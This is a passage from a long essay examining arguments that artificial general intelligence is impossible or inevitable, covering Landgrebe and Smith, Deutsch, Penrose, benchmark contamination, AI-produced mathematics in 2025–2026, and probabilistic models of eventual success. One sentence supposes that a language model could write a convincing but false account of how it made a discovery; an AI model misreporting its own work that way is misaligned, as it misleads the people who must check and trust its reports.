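In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) objects that the book confuses the claim that no *known* mathematics can adequately model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. The book's evidence supports the first claim, but its conclusion depends on the second.

Support for the second claim might look like the proof for the halting problem, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. Rapaport, who teaches at the same university as Smith, finds no such proof in the book. The book argues that the necessary mathematics would be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and it cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled such an advance out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't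 have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith ask too much of an AGI. They write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it. Their examples of machine failure include answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question and not understanding a pun, but people sometimes do both. Rapaport argues that every model leaves things out, including the models of the world that people carry in their heads, and that this is often useful. A balloonist who tried to track every atom in the balloon could never fly it.

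Landgrebe and Smith also say in the book that an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its errors grow exponentially. This would be a problem for a program that had to predict a whole conversation in advance. But a program that takes part in the conversation receives each reply and can adjust, as people do when a friend says something unexpected.

Rapaport compares the argument in Landgrebe and Smith's book to a proof that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, when people went by rocket. The comparison is a little unfair, because he can't say what the equivalent of the rocket is for AGI. He suggests combining machine learning with hand-written knowledge and methods of reasoning, which might or might not work. But he does show that the book has not proved AGI impossible, which is all he needs to show.

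Their 2026 paper, much of which criticises AI benchmarks, does not supply the missing proof. They describe their claim as universal, covering every future machine. But they address whether better mathematics or learning algorithms might eventually provide the models only by writing that they "do not think" the human mind can create such mathematics.

### Evolution had no model

Evolution produced human intelligence over hundreds of millions of years, without understanding creativity or modelling the brain. Random changes to DNA made some animals slightly different from their parents, and the changes that helped animals leave more offspring became more common.

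This is a problem for Deutsch if he means that nobody could create an AGI without first explaining creativity. If a blind process can produce creative beings, a programmer might set up a similar process and get a creative program that she doesn't understand. He can still say that people need an explanation in practice, because they don't have hundreds of millions of years to run such a process.

Evolution produced intelligence without anyone first obtaining a model of it. Landgrebe and Smith can correctly reply that evolution built organisms, not programs. But a computer can also run a process of variation and selection, so they need a separate reason to think that such a process could never work on programs.

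The theorem from van Rooij and her co-authors concerns learning to imitate human behaviour from examples, which is not what evolution did. But they also describe creating human-level intelligence as intractable in itself. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that anyone who believes this, and believes that people are physical, must accept either that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, or that human intelligence arose on Earth through an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds P = NP easier to believe.

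Intractability concerns how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, but evolution solved one problem of one size. A whole planet may have had enough resources to do that over billions of years, even if the task is far beyond any laboratory. Anyone who uses evolution as evidence that AGI is feasible therefore has to say how hard the problem was.

### How lucky was the Earth?

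*How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, estimates the computing power needed to simulate the nervous systems of all the animals that lived during a billion years of evolution. To finish within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The lower figure is about 25 trillion times the speed of the supercomputer Fugaku. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting directly for intelligence, since natural selection also favoured traits such as sharp teeth and resistance to disease, but nobody knows by how much.

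Even the upper figure might be too low, because it assumes that one run would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that all observers will find that intelligent life evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens. In a universe with 10²² planets like the Earth, there would be 10²¹ planets with observers if intelligence evolved on one in ten, and about a hundred if it evolved on one in 10²⁰. In the second case, a programmer who repeated their planet's history on a computer would almost certainly fail, and might have to simulate 10²⁰ Earths to succeed once.

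Whether people can learn anything from their own existence in this case depends on a dispute in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one is an observer. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Every observer in both universes sees that evolution succeeded, so this observation favours neither universe. According to the self-indication assumption, people should also think it more likely that they live in a universe with many observers. If each inhabited planet has about the same number of observers, this favours the first universe by 10¹⁹ to 1. Many philosophers distrust the self-indication assumption because it would let someone become almost certain that the universe is densely populated without making any astronomical observations.

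Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. The selection effect guarantees success only in the line of descent that leads to observers. Octopuses are not in that line, yet they can solve puzzles and learn from experience. Their last common ancestor with humans was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Crows also developed their problem-solving abilities largely separately from apes. So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal. These cases don't show how hard it was to produce the first nervous system, or to get from clever animals to people who do science.

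The timing of evolution's steps provides another clue. Suppose evolution has to complete *k* steps, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than the time T that a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the average gap between steps is about T/(*k* + 1), even if some steps are much harder than others. With a habitable period of 5.5 billion years and four hard steps, the gaps average 1.1 billion years. Nervous systems are only about 600 million years old, so it would be surprising if many such steps had happened since they appeared. This matters to programmers because they can start with something like a nervous system instead of reinventing the living cell.

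Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, with these corrections, a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument mostly holds. It gives some reason to think that the later steps towards intelligence were not astronomically hard. Repeating evolution on a computer is still impractical, since even one run at their lower estimate would need far more computing power than any existing machine has.

### Programs that nobody wrote

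Evolution works by trial and error with random changes, whereas gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, calculates in advance which small changes will help.

Suppose a program predicts a number by multiplying its input by a weight, *w*, which starts at 1. For an input of 2, the right answer is 6. The program answers 2, so it is wrong by 4, and its squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error with respect to *w*. Here the slope is −16, and because it is negative, increasing *w* will reduce the error. If the training method changes *w* by 0.05 times the slope, in the direction that reduces the error, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The program now answers 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, which gives the right answer.

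A large neural network has billions of weights, but an efficient calculation gives the slope for all of them together, so the computer doesn't have to try every combination. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used this method to find tens of millions of weights for the network that classified ImageNet pictures. No programmer could have worked out those numbers by hand, and nobody had to write down how pictures of cats differ from pictures of dogs.

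In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that systems as different as language models and game-playing programs rely on one kind of learning, in which feedback on performance gradually changes the system. They differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the feedback, which might come from who won a game or, for a language model, comes from the word that actually appeared next in a text. He thinks this answers an old argument that such simple learning is too limited to account for human abilities.

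Training thus shows that people can get a program without understanding the task well enough to write it. But training may not be able to find every program that exists. According to the universal approximation theorems, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that these theorems, too, prove only that the right weights exist, not that training on a finite set of examples will find them.

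Success also depends on the structure that engineers choose before training begins. Rothschild notes that modern networks go well beyond what earlier supporters of simple associative learning imagined. The ImageNet network, for example, looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in them. No learning method is best for every possible problem, so each depends on built-in assumptions that fit only some problems. Guerzhoy allows that people may never discover the right assumptions for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

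Guerzhoy surveys arguments against language models and finds that a surprising number amount to a claim about learning, that no feasible amount of data would be enough to find a program with human-level command of language, even if such a program exists and a network can represent it. If a human-level system ever appears, he expects people to see it working before anyone proves mathematically that it was possible.

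## What do existing AI systems show about these arguments?

If a machine did the full range of human intellectual work, that would show that AGI is possible without any need for the Turing principle, just as the first flight showed that aeroplanes were possible without any need for a theory. Deutsch takes a similar view of brain simulation. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *David Deutsch*, he said nobody can prove that it is possible "until they actually do it", unless they have a design that they can prove will work.

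A program's success at one task, such as winning at chess, leaves open whether any program could do another, such as running a hospital. But if a critic claims that no program can do a certain kind of work, a single program that does it would prove the claim wrong.

Penrose, Deutsch, and Landgrebe and Smith have all said that programs, or at least current ones, cannot do certain things, so a program that did them would count against their claims. No performance counts against Searle, because he denies that programs understand, not that they can perform.

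### New mathematics from computers

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished problems, written by mathematicians, whose answers a computer can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026).

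The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI (2026) published a corrected set of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had errors at about that rate, correcting them could account for less than half of the rise.

Unlike FrontierMath problems, open problems have no known answers, and OpenAI's early claims about them gave reason for caution. In October 2025 one of its managers wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

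Later claims have better support. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the answer. In August the company published ten more results, on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten have complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

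On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result used as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how closely efficient programs can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles.

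Much of this release is unverified. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had been formally checked. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, because nobody can judge its abilities properly from the successes alone.

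A Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement mathematicians wanted to prove. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. Five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem and said they were satisfied. But they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

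In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, disputes OpenAI's claim that this result is part of a solution to the Yang-Mills prize problem. The official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. When the long manuscript appeared, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few new ideas in it. He is questioning the value of the result, and the formal proof could be flawless even if he is right.

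A more recent claim concerns complexity theory, which several arguments about AGI rely on. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP means that some easily defined expressions take too many additions and multiplications to compute efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs, but that there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. The result doesn't settle P versus NP, but Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

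### Can any of this refute Penrose?

Penrose's Gödel argument implies that every program misses some mathematical truth that people can reach. No number of problems solved by AI systems could refute it. Any record of performance is finite, so a lookup table could produce it, and Penrose can always say that the program will fail on a question it hasn't been asked yet.

Lean proofs are particularly weak evidence against Penrose. Lean works with fixed axioms and rules, so a program could eventually find every proof Lean accepts, which Penrose never denied. The evidence that could in principle count against his view would come from neuroscience, if a computable model of neurons explained how mathematicians think without any new physics.

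The results do bear on a more practical claim, that programs can't do original mathematics without the insight that people get from conscious understanding. Penrose encouraged this idea with examples such as a chess position in *Shadows of the Mind*, in which a wall of pawns guaranteed White a draw. Deep Thought, one of the best chess computers of the time, captured a rook with one of those pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game. Ordinary players can see that the wall must stay closed, and Penrose took the mistake as a sign that the computer understood nothing about the game.

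The practical claim now looks wrong. Blind search would take far too long to find a proof many pages long, so the program must have some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones. Mathematicians use insight to do this. If we don't call it insight when a machine does it, then finding new proofs doesn't require insight.

A defender of Penrose could reply that the models' insight comes from people. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten people like Balaban would have solved the problem by the 1990s. The origin of another result is disputed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged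 that the company had used their data and ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI denied this.

These systems borrow human ideas, which is a good reason to doubt that they could have built mathematics from nothing. But human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, and we still credit them with insight when they complete a programme that someone else began. Anyone who objects that the systems borrow also gives up the practical claim, because they concede that a program can use human ideas to prove things that no human had proved.

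Penrose may no longer be committed to that claim. According to TubeGraph, a website of machine-written video summaries, he said in an interview that AI will probably surpass people in many tasks but will never be conscious. If the summary is accurate, most of the recent results don't surprise him. But his argument still implies that programs will fall short of people somewhere in mathematics. It would gain some support if programs stopped improving at a kind of problem that people solve reliably, no matter how much computing power the programs had.

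*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) treats Penrose as a prominent example of those who deny that AI understands sentences as humans do. It concludes that language models have a genuine form of understanding without any conscious experience, and that we should revise our idea of understanding accordingly. Penrose holds that understanding requires awareness, so the dispute is largely about what "understanding" means, and a program's exam results can't settle it.

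### Deutsch and the story behind a discovery

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the attempt to build an AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thinks the missing ingredient is a theory of how people create explanations, so a program that creates new explanations would count against him if its makers had no such theory.

Deutsch took much the same view ten years later in *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO. He called AI and AGI "almost the opposite" of each other. A useful AI has to do what its makers want, he said, whereas an AGI has to give answers that nobody could specify beforehand. He said no program could yet think as people do, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He also said that the power of AI amazed him every year, but he doesn't think that better AI brings anyone closer to AGI.

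The interviewer pointed out that AI had discovered new antibiotics. Deutsch replied that a program probably did this by matching the properties of chemicals with those of bacteria, which isn't explanatory knowledge. When Patel asked about a program that learns to make a fortune on the stock market, Deutsch credited the person who had the idea of how to search for profitable trades. Patel objected that programs such as AlphaZero start with an almost blank network and work out good moves for themselves. Deutsch accepted that this was possible in chess, but said that no AI could have had the idea of the smartphone.

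If the programmer gets the credit for everything new that a program produces, nothing a program does could count as creative, so Deutsch needs some limit on this credit. For example, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, if they are right, contain knowledge that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had. The engineers knew how to train a model, but that is different from knowing the proof, just as a teacher's skill is different from what her students later discover. Deutsch also holds that progress in mathematics will always need creativity, so he has to say either that these programs were creative or that solving a long-standing problem doesn't always count as progress.

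He could make a fair case for the latter, since a proof can show that something is true without explaining why. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. A program that produces correct proofs nobody can follow falls well short of what Deutsch means by an explainer.

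On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put a possible test to David Deutsch during a public conversation in Berlin, which Deutsch joined by video (Telecomlive, *Would that be enough to convince you*). Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning given motivations into actions.

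If a program worked out quantum gravity and explained how it did so, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But a program could fail this test and still be an AGI, since no person has worked out quantum gravity either. Examiners would also have to check the program's account against a record of what it did, because language models learn from many accounts of scientific discoveries and could write a convincing one whether or not it was true.

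The October manuscripts already raise this problem. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, and the company hasn't published its prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what Deutsch asks for. He could still say that the company supplied the motivation by telling it to look for interesting problems.

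Deutsch's claim of "no progress whatever" is therefore now plainly false if progress means that programs can do more of the intellectual work that only people used to do. But as far as anyone has shown, there is still no accepted theory of creativity of the sort he wants, so by that standard he may still be right.

### Are the tests any good?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers can't cope with open-ended situations because nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system. AI systems' high test scores seem to be evidence against this argument, and much of their 2026 paper attacks the tests.

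Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether programs can fix real faults in published software. Leading systems scored nearly 80 per cent on a version called SWE-bench Verified, whose problems people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that those solutions were in their training data. Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, which includes private software, when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap.

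Landgrebe and Smith give similar evidence about other tests. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

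This is good evidence that the scores are unreliable, but only some of it suggests they are too high. Many of the faulty SWE-bench problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a program look worse than it is. The 138 problems were 27.6 per cent of the whole set, so the flawed ones were about a sixth of it. Memorisation and faulty marking distort the score in opposite directions, and the audit doesn't show which effect is larger.

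Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't show that AGI is impossible. They also predict that the machines will fail if examiners use material that was kept out of training, keep renewing it, and prevent companies from tuning their systems to it. Their reason is that the machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

The prediction that machines will fail in situations missing from their training material is already false if taken literally. Nearly every long conversation contains sequences that no model has seen, and models still reply sensibly. When a model proves an open problem, the proof can't have been in its training material either, unless someone had already found it. The prediction is more plausible if it means that machines will fail in unfamiliar *kinds* of situation.

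ARC-AGI-3 is a test of roughly that ability. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

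The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher one used features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a game. The 62.7 per cent score is the right one for comparing models. But the argument about AGI concerns what any program can do, and a model together with its harness is also a program, so 99.9 per cent is more relevant to that argument as long as nobody built knowledge of the particular games into the harness. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

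Landgrebe and Smith discuss neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath, but their theory suggests two replies. One is that Goodhart's law applies again. The foundation keeps the test games secret, but companies know what type of game to expect and could train their models on thousands of similar ones. Such training could explain the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months, but so could the models having become much better at learning.

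Their better reply is that games and formal proofs have fixed rules. They distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, and they never claimed that computers would fail at logic systems. This reply protects their main thesis about people and societies, but it also means that a machine could surpass every mathematician without counting against them, and mathematics is a large part of what people usually mean by intellectual work.

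Van Rooij and her co-authors predicted that AI systems would be "decoys" that behave wrongly in exponentially many situations. This prediction is harder to test, because a system could fit that description and still fail very rarely. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ situations that take 1,000 bits to describe, and a system that got 2⁹⁰⁰ of them wrong would fail in fewer than one in 10³⁰. Nobody would be likely to ever see it make a mistake.

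Better tests would help everyone in this dispute. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and should adapt methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. The episode also discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to small movements by the people who questioned him. A Lean proof avoids this problem because no hint from the examiner can make an invalid proof pass, but few kinds of work can be checked so strictly.

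The clearest evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's view would be a system that did a job such as teaching a class or running a business for years, through changes nobody had planned for, about as reliably as people do. They point to software as evidence that machines can't do this, and cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of what can happen when companies deploy AI-written code. They also grant that language models are very effective at writing software if people review the results carefully. A company could test their view by measuring how much of that review it can drop before failures outnumber those its human programmers used to cause.

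## What would make AGI inevitable rather than only possible?

Even if people could build an AGI with resources they can obtain, somebody would still have to do it. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable therefore needs a further premise to show that somebody will.

### Somewhere in the multiverse

In the glossary of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch counts an environment as physically possible if and only if it exists somewhere in the multiverse. But he doesn't claim that everything possible exists in our universe.

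On Deutsch's view, a fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads every time in about one universe in 10³⁰, so nobody should bet on seeing it happen. If no law of physics forces a civilisation to build AGI, the same reasoning that implies it is built in some universes also implies that in others people learn everything they need to know and never build it.

In his chapter on time travel, Deutsch goes further and writes that if physics continues to allow travel into the past, achieving it will become a technological problem that "will eventually be solved". That is a prediction about what people will do, and the existence of parallel universes doesn't support it. It assumes that, given enough time, people solve every technological problem that is physically possible to solve.

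Deutsch may have had the same premise in mind when he later called AGI "inevitable". In the talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he and Siskin say that AGI is "inevitable but very hard" and that there is no sign that it is imminent.

The last chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* contains a counterexample to this premise. Deutsch imagines an ancient master builder who, by a fluke, foresees exactly what today's engineers can do. The builder confidently predicts mile-high cathedrals by the year 2000, because modern people could build one with a smaller share of their wealth than he would need for a modest cathedral. His prediction fails because he is wrong about what people want.

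The cosmologist Frank Tipler replied that this was a poor example. He argued that a mile-high building would cost far too much and might be beyond present technology, because otherwise some government would already have built one for the prestige. He has a point, since the tallest building in the world is only about half a mile high. But Tipler added that someone will eventually build the cathedral, which assumes the premise that Deutsch's example was meant to challenge.

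### Tipler's omega point

Tipler had a bolder argument, which derives the future of intelligence from the Turing principle itself. Deutsch sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer needs unlimited memory and an unlimited number of steps. If such a computer is physically possible, the universe must allow infinitely many steps of computation.
2. Most models of the universe don't allow this. In most of those that expand for ever, energy becomes so thinly spread that a computer could complete only finitely many steps. The exception is a universe that collapses in a Big Crunch while its shape oscillates faster and faster. The oscillations supply unlimited energy, and infinitely many steps fit into the finite time before the end.
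3. These oscillations are unstable, so someone has to keep steering the universe back on course.
4. Steering requires a constant supply of new knowledge, and only intelligent beings can create it. Intelligence will therefore spread through space and survive until the end.

Tipler called the end of this process the omega point. Deutsch adds that human bodies couldn't survive near it, so people would have to transfer their minds, which he regards as programs, to sturdier hardware. If humans decline to take part, some other intelligent species will carry out the process instead. This argument for the inevitability of minds on computers therefore doesn't depend on what humans want.

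It does so by strengthening the Turing principle. Deutsch considered whether the principle requires a universal computer to exist in all universes or only in some. He wrote that "all" seemed too strong to express the ordinary idea of possibility, "some" seemed too weak to explain anything, and "most" would need an arbitrary figure such as 85 per cent. He agreed with Tipler that "all" was the most natural choice, "given what little we know", which is a weak basis for a conclusion about the fate of the universe.

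Astronomy undermined the argument in 1998, a year after Deutsch's book came out, when two teams studying exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Unless something reverses this, there will be no Big Crunch and no omega point. Deutsch had criticised an imagined sceptic for doubting that the principle holds for infinitely many steps of computation when all our experience is of finite ones, but that doubt now looks sensible.

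Losing the omega point does little to weaken the case that AGI is possible, because a program that does a brain's work needs only finite memory and time. But it removes the only direct argument from the Turing principle to AGI's inevitability. Even that argument would have had little bearing on the next few centuries, since Tipler's first deadline was about five billion years away, when the Sun will become a red giant.

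### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a more careful version of the premise that people eventually solve every solvable technological problem. His technological completion conjecture is that unless scientific and technological efforts "effectively cease", people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

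Bostrom argues that projects get easier even while nobody is working on them. General advances in knowledge and instruments may open another route to the same capability, or make the original route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If governments abandoned AGI in 2030, for example, a small group in 2130 might assemble one from cheap parts and textbook methods. Funding decisions would then affect when people get a capability, but not whether they get it.

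He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. First, some technology might be consistent with physics but so difficult that even endless effort would never produce it. Landgrebe and Smith believe something like this about AGI. Second, people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research in general continues. Even if the conjecture is true, research might stop before it is complete, for instance because humanity dies out.

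Bostrom also points out that a civilisation may not use every capability it has. It could know how to make an AGI and decide not to run one. So even if the conjecture is true and research never stops, it doesn't quite follow that an AGI will exist.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg observes that people can't build every possible machine. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while any civilisation has finite resources and time. He finds this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that a person or small group wanted.

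Sandberg supports the conjecture with old ideas that were later realized. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter, and Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s that engineers had mostly built by 1991. But a list of successes doesn't show how many ideas were never realized. Sandberg also notes that Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts accurately enough. If so, the machine was feasible for more than 150 years before anyone finished it.

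### Chalmers and "absent defeaters"

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that there will be human-level AI "before long, absent defeaters", and that far more intelligent systems will follow. One of his arguments for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI.

This establishes only that intelligent beings have the capacity to create other intelligent systems. To argue that they will use it, Chalmers relies on the general principle that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using this capacity. Possible defeaters include a nuclear war, a lack of interest and a ban.

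Chalmers argues that AI will come "absent defeaters", and his paper uses "defeaters" for things that prevent people from using a capacity they have. If scientists discovered that nobody could ever emulate a brain, for example, that would not be a defeater, because it would show that the capacity had never existed and that one of his premises was false. He admits that some cases are unclear. A shortage of resources might prevent people from using a capacity, or it might mean that they never had it. Rationally Speaking (2009), a blog whose author had heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, interpreted the phrase more broadly, as absent "anything that may get in the way". On that reading the argument is nearly empty, because it predicts only that AI will come unless something stops it.

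The narrower definition makes the argument worth discussing, but it does not settle how likely the defeaters are. Prinz (2013) makes this point in a reply to Chalmers and concludes that superintelligence is likely "but not quite inevitable".

Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents AGI, it will most likely be that people don't want to create it or act to stop it. He doubts that efforts to stop it could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build AGI first.

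### Adding up the yearly chances

Mathematics gives some support to the idea that whatever can happen will eventually happen. Suppose that in every year without an AGI there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody builds one. The chance that nobody has built one after *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after a century and less than 1 per cent after 500 years. This chance keeps shrinking towards zero, as it would with any constant yearly chance above zero.

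The argument depends on the chance staying constant. Suppose instead that it is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second if the first year fails, 1/16 in the third if the second fails too, and so on. Success is possible every year, but the chance that it never comes is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

The product is 3/4 after one year, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three. Each factor 1 − 1/*k*² equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/*k*², so most of the terms cancel, and after *n* years the chance of no success is

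(*n* + 2) / (2(*n* + 1)).

As *n* grows, this approaches one half. So there is an even chance that nobody ever succeeds.

A falling chance doesn't always have this effect. If the yearly chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of no success after *n* years is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks to zero.

| Chance in each year, if nobody has succeeded yet | Chance of no success in 99 years | Chance of no success ever |
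|---|---|---|
| 1/100 every year | 37% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 1% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 50.5% | 50% |

Suppose success isn't certain in any single year. It is still certain eventually if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. Otherwise, there is some chance that it never comes. For example, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never reaches 0.65.

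The yearly chance of AGI would rise if Bostrom is right that general progress makes every project easier. It would fall if researchers ran out of promising ideas, or if a taboo took hold and grew stronger. Whether the sum of the yearly chances is finite depends on the chances in the very distant future, and nobody can estimate the chance for the year 5000.

Some events could also end all attempts permanently. Suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that someone builds an AGI and a chance *q* that humanity dies out first. The chance that AGI ever arrives is then

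*p* / (*p* + *q*).

If *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 0.1 per cent, this is about 91 per cent. If both are 0.1 per cent, it is 50 per cent. The conditions Bostrom and Chalmers attach to their conclusions can therefore make a large difference.

If the whole world stopped working on AGI for fifty years and then went back to a constant yearly chance of building it, AGI would come later but would be just as certain. The halt would add fifty zeros to the sum of the yearly chances, which would still grow without limit.

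All of these figures assume that AGI is feasible. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people could never build it can't consistently be more than 90 per cent confident that people eventually will.

AGI is therefore inevitable if people are able to build it, if civilisation and research last, and if somebody keeps trying with a chance of success that doesn't fall too fast. The last condition depends partly on human choices, about which there is some historical evidence.

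### Technologies that people left alone

The research group AI Impacts collects cases in which people held back from a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot, but didn't pursue the technology because of concerns about harms that wouldn't directly affect them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three examples:

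- **Geoengineering.** Deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even research into it.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it entirely. In the United States, safety oversight has made plants ten times as expensive to build.
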